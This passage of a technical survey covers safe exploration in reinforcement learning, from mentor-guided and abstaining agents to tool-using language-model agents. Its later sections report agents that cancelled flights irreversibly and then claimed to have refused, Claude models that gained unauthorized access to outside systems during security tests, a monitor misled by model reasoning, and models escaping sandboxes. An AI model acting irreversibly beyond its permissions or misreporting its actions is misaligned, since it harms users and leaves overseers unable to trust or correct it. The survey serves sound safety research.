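A Bayesian agent can reasonably stop exploring. Suppose action A always earns 0.5. Action B earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it earns 0 forever, which the agent at first considers 50 percent likely. In an example that Cohen and colleagues work out, the agent tries B at step 100, gets 0, and now puts the chance that B never pays at 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another trial has a value of 0.45 if B never pays, because the agent gives up one step's reward, and at most 1 if it does. The expected value is at most

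(102/103)·0.45 + (1/103)·1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from staying with A. The agent may miss a fortune by stopping, so it is not asymptotically optimal, but given its beliefs another trial is a bad bet.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor in the long run while asking the mentor for help less and less often. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and before each step it estimates how much those beliefs would change if the mentor took over for a while. It is more likely to hand over control when the expected change is larger.

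Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep learning a fixed amount forever, and its probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. By then it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get. If its own plan would get less, it would change the plan. Its value therefore ends up at least as high as the mentor's.

In a simulation on a 10 by 10 grid, each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that subtracted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7 percent of its steps.

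The guarantee covers only exploration. When Mentee acts by itself, it follows the plan it currently believes is best, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong generalization could still lead the agent to destruction.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses part of this gap with an agent whose prior beliefs allow rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step and believes a new plan would earn 1 forever with probability 1 − p and −L forever with probability p. It would prefer the new plan only if p were below 0.1/(1 + L). With L = 99, that threshold is 0.1 percent, but it would be 10 percent if the agent's prior allowed no reward below 0.

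The agent also hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1, and at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). They also prove that the agent's own plans never cause a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has caused it. An event is simple if a short computer program can recognize it from the history. The guarantee covers dangers that nobody listed in advance, but not those that only a long program can recognize. It also no longer rules out an event once a mentor has caused it.

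The agent is an idealization that no computer can run exactly, and it becomes independent of its mentor very slowly. At step t, the theorem's schedule starts a handover to the mentor with probability t^(−1/3), lasting ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the mentor is still in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps and 10 percent after about 50 billion.

### Better than the mentor, with finitely many possibilities

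An agent can pursue a more ambitious goal if it faces only a limited number of possible worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both an MDP with finitely many states and how an advisor behaves in it. The only requirements on the advisor are that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that, in every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability.

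The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it over a short interval. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. The agent learns at least a minimum amount, on average, from each handover. Because its list of hypotheses is finite, the total it can learn is limited, so handovers remain few.

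With a discount factor γ, the agent effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves that regret against the *best* policy grows like this horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of handovers grows like its fourth root. A horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 handovers. A horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 1 million and 100 handovers, so the average regret per step falls from 10 to 1 percent. These figures leave out factors for the number of hypotheses and the quality of the advisor.

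Some risk remains because the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and it could drop the true one. With 10 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.1 percent, the chance of this is at most 0.9 percent. Without the threshold, a single far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent asking for help indefinitely.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner request a different kind of help, a record of what happens when a policy it specifies is run. In a large class of MDPs with traps, the paper's algorithm has a form of regret of order √T and requests only about log T steps of these records. However, Plaut and colleagues point out that both quantities can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. The method also requires a simulator, or some other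 place where the policy can run without harm.

### Survival as a product

Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent often can't learn about each state separately. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many situations and at first ignore reward to concentrate on survival. Suppose an AI system has to choose between operating and waiting for each patient with a spot on an X-ray, and either choice can be fatal if it is wrong. The system may ask an experienced doctor what to do. Let μₜ be the probability that its choice for patient t causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T cases without one is then

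μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Regret here is the doctor's survival probability minus the system's, and it has to fall to zero as the number of cases, T, grows. Since small risks add up, a falling average risk per case is not enough. For a 99 percent chance of avoiding any catastrophe over a million cases, the risk per case has to be about one in 100 million. The system therefore needs the length of its task as an input and has to be more cautious when the task is longer.

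The system never observes μₜ, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. Its only feedback is the doctor's answers. The share of cases in which it asks the doctor must also fall to zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

To learn anything about cases in which it did not ask, the system needs some link between cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

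|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·(distance between x and x′).

The left side compares two actions for the same patient, the one the doctor would take and the one the doctor took for a similar patient. If L is 0.1 per millimetre and the doctor operated on a 3-millimetre spot, operating on a 3.1-millimetre spot adds at most 1 percentage point of risk compared with what the doctor would do.

SafeOpt also relies on a limit of this kind, but it needs the value of L to calculate a safe step. Here the agent needs only a way to measure how far the present case is from past ones. The assumption can still fail if the measure leaves out something important. If risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar.

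### Why rare questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with local generalization, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a share of cases that shrinks toward zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never causes one.

The proof divides the range of inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is safe at the edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalization allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. Each section has its own coin toss, so asking about one reveals nothing about the others.

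Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections, a million cases and 1,000 questions. The agent must guess in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it is wrong in about 450,000 cases. The wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the risks add up to 450,000/40,000 = 11.25. The chance of survival is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, each section would be so narrow that a wrong choice would carry almost no risk, and the agent would survive about 88 percent of the time by guessing. The proof uses a number in between, which is always possible if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of cases.

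### Mentors whose behaviour is learnable

The doctor in this proof follows a rule that changes unpredictably between thousands of tiny size ranges. A more realistic doctor might operate on every spot above a certain size. The system then only has to find that threshold, and it learns about many other cases from each answer.

Two standard measures describe how hard such a class of rules is to learn. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for threshold rules, because no such rule would operate on the smaller of two spots but not the larger. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make by choosing cases one at a time. It is infinite for threshold rules, because the adversary can keep choosing sizes within the range where the threshold could still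 lie.

Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can be safe and self-sufficient if it knows a class of rules that contains the mentor's and that class has a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the cases are "smooth", meaning that an adversary may choose the distribution of the next case but cannot concentrate it too heavily on a few possibilities. These are the same conditions under which learning is possible when mistakes are harmless.

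The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar cases. The learner gives each candidate rule a weight, lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor, and uses the weights to propose an action. The agent takes this action only if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and the test limits the harm from each one.

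The test depends on local generalization. Without it, any departure from the mentor's choice could guarantee a catastrophe, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove this is impossible even for some classes with finite VC dimension and smooth cases.

### From survival to reward in three steps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might never do anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) studies an agent that must also earn reward and can ask a mentor for help. The agent acts in an MDP that may have infinitely many states and irreversible actions, and it is never reset. Regret compares its reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so if an irreversible mistake leaves the agent with low reward where the mentor would have earned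 high reward, the whole difference counts.

Plaut and colleagues build the solution from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. The starting point is a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. The new learner asks at random on k of the T steps and learns only from those. It makes about T/k times as many mistakes.
2. The familiarity test is then added. The agent follows the learner in familiar states and the mentor in unfamiliar ones, which turns few mistakes into little total risk.
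3. The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that an agent with so little total risk also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes each state, L is 1, and the agent acts for T = 100 million steps. The theorem then sets k to T^(3/4), or a million questions. If the original learner would make one mistake, the new one makes about 100. The familiarity limit is 1/√T = 0.0001, so each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 0.01 at most. The familiarity test requires about 10,000 more questions. These numbers ignore constants and logarithms.

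The third reduction works because the algorithm never observes the survival probabilities, so its guarantee holds for *every* set of numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfies local generalization. Those numbers could be a delivery robot's chances of avoiding the stairs or its chances of reaching a room with a parcel. A parked robot avoids every crash but delivers nothing, so it would not meet the guarantee for the second set. An agent that meets the guarantee for every such set must move between states almost as the mentor would.

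Let R be the bound on total risk. In total, the agent's mistakes change the probabilities of reaching any set of states by at most R. Each change can affect the reward on all the remaining steps, so over T steps the agent loses at most T·R from being in worse states. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, the agent loses at most another R from taking worse actions in those states, which brings the total to at most (T + 1)·R. With R = 0.01 and 100 million steps, the agent loses at most about a million points out of a possible 100 million.

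This also limits the chance of falling into a permanent trap. In this example, if a trap early in the run eliminates half of all possible reward, and the agent otherwise does no better than the mentor, the chance of falling into it is at most 2 percent.

### The price of dimension

Most states take more than one number to describe. If they take n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

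T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms and other factors. Average regret per step is then of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so halving it takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps.

| Numbers per state, n | Regret | Increase in steps needed to halve average regret | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 16 times | 3% |
| 3 | T^(7/8) | 256 times | 18% |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | about 4.2 million times | 53% |

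The familiarity test causes this, because the agent needs about 10 past cases to have one within 0.1 of every possible state in one dimension, but on the order of 10 billion in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded examples could replace many questions. A good description of the state might also need far fewer numbers than the raw data, since most of the pixels in an X-ray are irrelevant to the decision.

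The theorem is therefore strong evidence that safe and useful learning is possible without resets, but, as Plaut and colleagues acknowledge, it does not provide a practical method. They note that the algorithm has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and nobody knows how to do that. Their agent also aims only to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best policy even if its advisor seldom follows that policy. However, unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs does not need a finite list of possible worlds.

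### Abstaining instead of asking

A mentor may be unavailable for some systems, or too slow to answer. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to do nothing. In each round the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers, and either abstains or commits to a policy it already has. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large, so the agent can't build up enough reward beforehand to cover it, as a conservative bandit would.

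An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is, and the agent knows that committing is beneficial at the origin. The average reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so a catastrophe can occur only far from the origin. This is again a Lipschitz assumption, but it limits how quickly the average reward can fall rather than how low it can go.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that a careless first trial can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the first input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If L is 1 and committing earns 1 minus the distance, the possible losses are 1, 3, 7 and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, they add 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round, as standard bandit algorithms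 do when they try every action once, has infinite expected regret. Waiting for a fixed number of rounds before the first trial doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed small probability.

The theorem requires inputs whose average distance is infinite. If inputs could be at most about a million away, the expected loss in this example would be only about 20. A patient would still find little comfort in that average, since it includes a small chance of losing a million.

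The other negative result shows that caution can't always help. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is also the number of rounds, and consider two possible worlds that both satisfy the assumptions. In the first, committing always earns 1. In the second, committing earns 1 at the origin and L less for each unit of distance, so it earns 1 − L·T at distance T. An agent that never commits loses T points in the first world, and one that commits even once loses L·T − 1 in the second. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in before its first trial, so its regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of them. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, with distance in place of the unknown effects of an action.

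### Learning inside a trusted region

Between these extremes, the agent can learn from inputs that are only moderately unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cubes with side length T^(−1/(n+2)) and estimates the average reward for committing in each one. It keeps committing in a cube until the upper confidence bound on the reward, with an allowance for differences within the cube, is negative, and then abstains there from then on.

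The algorithm therefore restricts where it learns but explores optimistically within that region. For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8, so a single trial can lose about 13.8·L on average. With one-dimensional inputs, the agent has about 2,800 intervals to test, and it may lose repeatedly in each harmful interval before it stops testing it. SafeOpt would instead expand outwards from the origin and test only points it could certify as safe.

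If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball. The second is the reward that the agent may miss by abstaining outside it, at most 1 point per round. For any fixed distribution, the share of inputs outside the ball shrinks to zero as T grows, so average regret does too. The negative result avoids this conclusion by moving the inputs further away as T increases.

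The logarithms make the guarantee weak for short runs. If L + σ² is 1 and constants are ignored, an agent that always abstains has a better regret bound until about 25 million rounds with one-dimensional inputs, and until about 10²⁰ rounds with two-dimensional ones. The algorithm must also be given L and the size of the noise.

This agent explores farther from what it knows when the task is longer, whereas Plaut and colleagues' mentor-guided agents become more cautious. The trusted region grows with the number of rounds, T, because a fixed loss matters less when the agent has more rounds to make up for it. Suppose that any trial at a distance of more than 10 would kill a patient. In a task of 1,000 rounds, the region's radius is 6.9, so the agent never makes such a trial. In a task of a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, so the agent may make one. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in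 their model are irreparable only for a given T, and suggest studying traps that the agent could not escape in any number of later rounds.

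## Whether the assumptions hold for advanced AI agents, 2016 to 2026

The guarantees so far depend on someone who knows the system fairly well, such as an engineer who can bound a slope or a doctor who can answer questions. AI safety researchers took up safe exploration because they expected future agents to work in environments that nobody knows as well.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter that climbs automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such a rule works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but an agent that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways to list. According to the paper, better exploration can also be more dangerous, because an agent that follows a coherent bad plan may do more harm than one that acts at random.

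Most of the remedies suggested in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are familiar from earlier sections: learning from demonstrations, practising in simulation, exploring freely where any error is recoverable, and taking only actions that a trusted policy could recover from. The paper offers some hope that a little prior knowledge can help a lot. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that a book is safer than a live tiger. It offers less hope for having people check risky actions, because an agent may explore too often or too fast for them to keep up. The agent therefore has to judge for itself which actions need checking, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

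### Exploring within and across episodes

An agent that learns in episodes can explore in two ways. Exploration *within* an episode helps the agent in that same episode, as when a delivery robot looks round a corner to see whether the lift is working. Exploration *across* episodes sacrifices some reward now to improve later episodes, as when a training algorithm sends the robot down an untried corridor. Training a robot to do well on each trip encourages the first kind of exploration, but designers have to add the second. On this view, research on safe exploration is mainly about making exploration across episodes less harmful. The distinction becomes less clear if an agent learns continuously and never resets.

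Low regret implies safety only if the reward reflects the catastrophe. If it does, and the catastrophe is worse than all other losses combined, a learner with low regret has to avoid it. Safe exploration can then reasonably be described as good learning, but this description doesn't provide the knowledge needed to achieve it. The Heaven or Hell problem shows that no learner can guarantee low regret without such knowledge. If the reward leaves out the catastrophe, a learner can cause it and still have low regret. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for closing support tickets, deleting a customer database along the way doesn't add to its regret.

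An agent may also explore in pursuit of the wrong goal. Suppose it has trained in mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and has learned to seek the arrow. In a new maze with the arrow elsewhere, it will explore efficiently to find the arrow, but it has no reason to find out whether its designers wanted it to reach the exit instead. An agent uncertain about its goal would have a reason to ask, but its designers would have to give it the right uncertainty. The theorems in earlier sections don't address this problem because they take the reward and the safety limits as given.

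### A safe start and a distance for software agents

Many recent agents are language models that can use software tools to edit files, run commands or send messages. The comparison below between these agents and the theory's assumptions is an inference, not an established result.

The obvious safe starting point is read-only access. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. The most reversible class, which includes read-only tools, contains 62 percent of them, and the least reversible contains 21 percent. The system puts calls it doesn't recognize in the least reversible class, a pessimistic rule like SafeOpt's. The labels are drafts, and Sufi reviewed 150 tools with AI assistance, rating 148 of them. He agreed with the draft label for 75 and chose a less reversible class for 67.

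Reading can also be unsafe, because an agent that has read private data can leak it through a later web request that would otherwise be safe. The safety of a call therefore depends on what came before, as in an MDP. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before every change would have applied to 18 of those actions. A rule that also required approval for possible leaks would have applied to all 29. The 11 additional cases all depend on treating web requests as possible leaks.

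A useful distance between situations is harder to define for AI agents. SafeOpt can use a test at 3 milliamps to estimate the effect of 4 milliamps because nearby currents have similar effects. But when two commands differ by one character, one can delete a temporary folder and the other a company's records. With a distance based on the text of commands, safety would therefore change abruptly between some neighboring commands, and the step-size rule would certify no step there. Safety might change more gradually with a distance based on consequences, but to measure that distance the agent would need to predict the consequences, which is the original problem.

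### A hand-written margin

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores actions by how well an agent could reverse them, which is one possible substitute for a safety margin. A person lists in advance which tool reverses which, how confident they are in each match and how much the reversal loses. Before each tool call, the system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, scores each step from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest score. If the person is fully confident that a cancellation would reverse a booking, but 10 percent would be lost to a fee, the score is 0.9. If the loss is 30 percent, the score is 0.7, and the system blocks the booking because the threshold is 0.8. An action that has an irreversible effect on the outside world scores 0.

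Kang and colleagues tested this rule with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. With the rule, four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 points higher on the airline tasks, but five scored lower on the shop tasks, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, so they show the drawbacks of caution better than its benefits.

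The score is only as good as the person's description of the tools, because it doesn't come from measurements as SafeOpt's margin does. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps POLAR finds don't prove that recovery would succeed.

### Undo as a reset

An agent that could undo any action would need neither a margin nor a slope. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes an agent that estimates how often it gets back to its previous state within a fixed number of steps after each action, and penalizes actions from which it rarely returns. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the agent goes back to the previous state. In a grid world with a cliff, the method reduced falls by 99.8 percent. The paper's tests suggest that most of the gain came from going back, which is possible in a simulator because the program can restore the earlier state.

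Real software can sometimes do the same. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves the affected files or settings before any destructive action. *Planarian* (2026) points out that saved states also help an agent solve hard problems by letting it try several plans without one interfering with another. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still.

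Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An agent can therefore restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo a leak once an outsider has read the file.

Restoring a saved copy can do harm even when it succeeds. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then another writer changed it. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original text exactly but erased the other writer's work. Merging the two versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone else to resolve. This problem doesn't arise in the theory of MDPs, where a reset returns the whole world to its starting state, but a software backup restores only part of the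 world, and other people may already have built on the rest.

### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8 percent of 998,481 sampled tool calls by agents using the company's models appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each call independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and most are likely intentional and harmless. A Claude model classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see everything that happened after each one.

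About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved. But human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve actions automatically more often than new users do, though they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works well when damage builds up slowly, but it can't prevent harm from an irreversible call that finishes before anyone can react.

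Coding agents sometimes do serious damage during routine work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues. Of those failures, 326 were of high or critical severity, and over 65 percent of the 547 happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. These figures come from problem reports, so they don't show how often agents fail overall.

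### Whether agents know when to stop

An agent that relies on a mentor, or on the option to abstain, has to recognize when it should not act alone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction between two records, which gives the agent a good reason to refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and one that chooses at random gets at most a quarter right.

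Each of 17 models attempted every task once. The tasks came in pairs, one that the model should do and one where it should hold back. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 percent of the first kind but correctly held back on only 59.1 percent of the second. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had seen it before failing in 74 percent of the failures.

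Liu and colleagues also recorded what the agents did, and what they told the user, in the tasks where they should have held back.

| Went ahead with the task | Told the user it was refusing or asked a question | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | 59.9% |
| no | no | 17.8% |
| yes | no | 19.7% |
| yes | yes | 2.6% |

The last row includes agents that acted irreversibly and then claimed to have refused. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

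Agents that could change something held back correctly in 58.5 percent of cases, compared with 61.8 percent for agents that only had to write a report. A safe learner should need stronger evidence before taking an action it can't undo, and these results show little sign of that.

The models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the newest, and newer ones may do better. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were more accurate than their predecessors at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at completing tasks but got worse at holding back. The pairs also illustrate the problem with distance, because changing one field in a record can make the right action wrong. The connection to Lipschitz constants is an inference. Liu and colleagues also chose the pairs to have this property, so the pairs don't show how common such abrupt changes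 are in ordinary work.

### When a test area is not sealed

Developers can avoid many of these problems by letting agents make mistakes in a sandbox, a test area cut off from real systems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, treats this as mandatory because an agent exploring a live website might press a real delete button thousands of times overnight.

A sandbox protects outside systems only if it is isolated from them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In all four, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had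 left it connected.

This kind of error can go unnoticed for months. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. The models encountered considerable evidence that the systems were real, but Anthropic concluded that they tended to disregard or misinterpret it. Telling an agent that its mistakes are harmless may therefore remove a safeguard that is needed if the sandbox fails.

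Other safeguards can depend on the same false assumption. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail in 1 percent of runs, both fail in 1 of every 10,000 runs when their failures are independent, but in up to 1 of every 100 when the failures share a cause.

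Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Both points support using sandboxes, but Anthropic calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense". The July announcement also mentions that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment, so a sandbox can fail through the agent's actions as well as through the way people set it up.

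### Can engineering supply the assumptions?

The case for optimism is that engineers can build a safe start and a reset instead of having to discover them. *What Broke & Why* recommends moving agents from recorded examples to a sandbox and then to dry runs, and requiring human confirmation for risky actions on live systems. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that tries each action in a copy of the network first and may take only reversible actions by itself. A person must authorize anything permanent. In the terms of the theory, limited permissions are the safe start, the copy provides a reset and the person is a mentor.

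Requiring human approval can also be practical. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. One person can manage that for a single agent, but probably not for a thousand.

Moving from one stage to the next still requires an assumption about how similar the stages are. If an agent completes 10,000 independent sandbox tasks without a serious error, its error rate on such tasks is below about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence. Even if live tasks resemble the sandbox tasks, a million of them could include 300 serious errors at that rate. SafeOpt can calculate how far a result extends because it assumes a bound on the slope or a kernel, but nobody has a comparable measure of the difference between a simulated customer and a real one.

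General agents make this objection stronger because people use them for tasks that their designers never considered. A designer can give the agent fewer permissions, but every restriction also prevents it from doing some useful work.

This matters less if agents can do most of their work where mistakes are reversible. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent suggests that they currently can. But nearly half of the tool calls in that sample were for software engineering, where it is easy to keep copies and old versions. As agents take on more work in finance or medicine, the share of their actions that cannot be undone may well rise.
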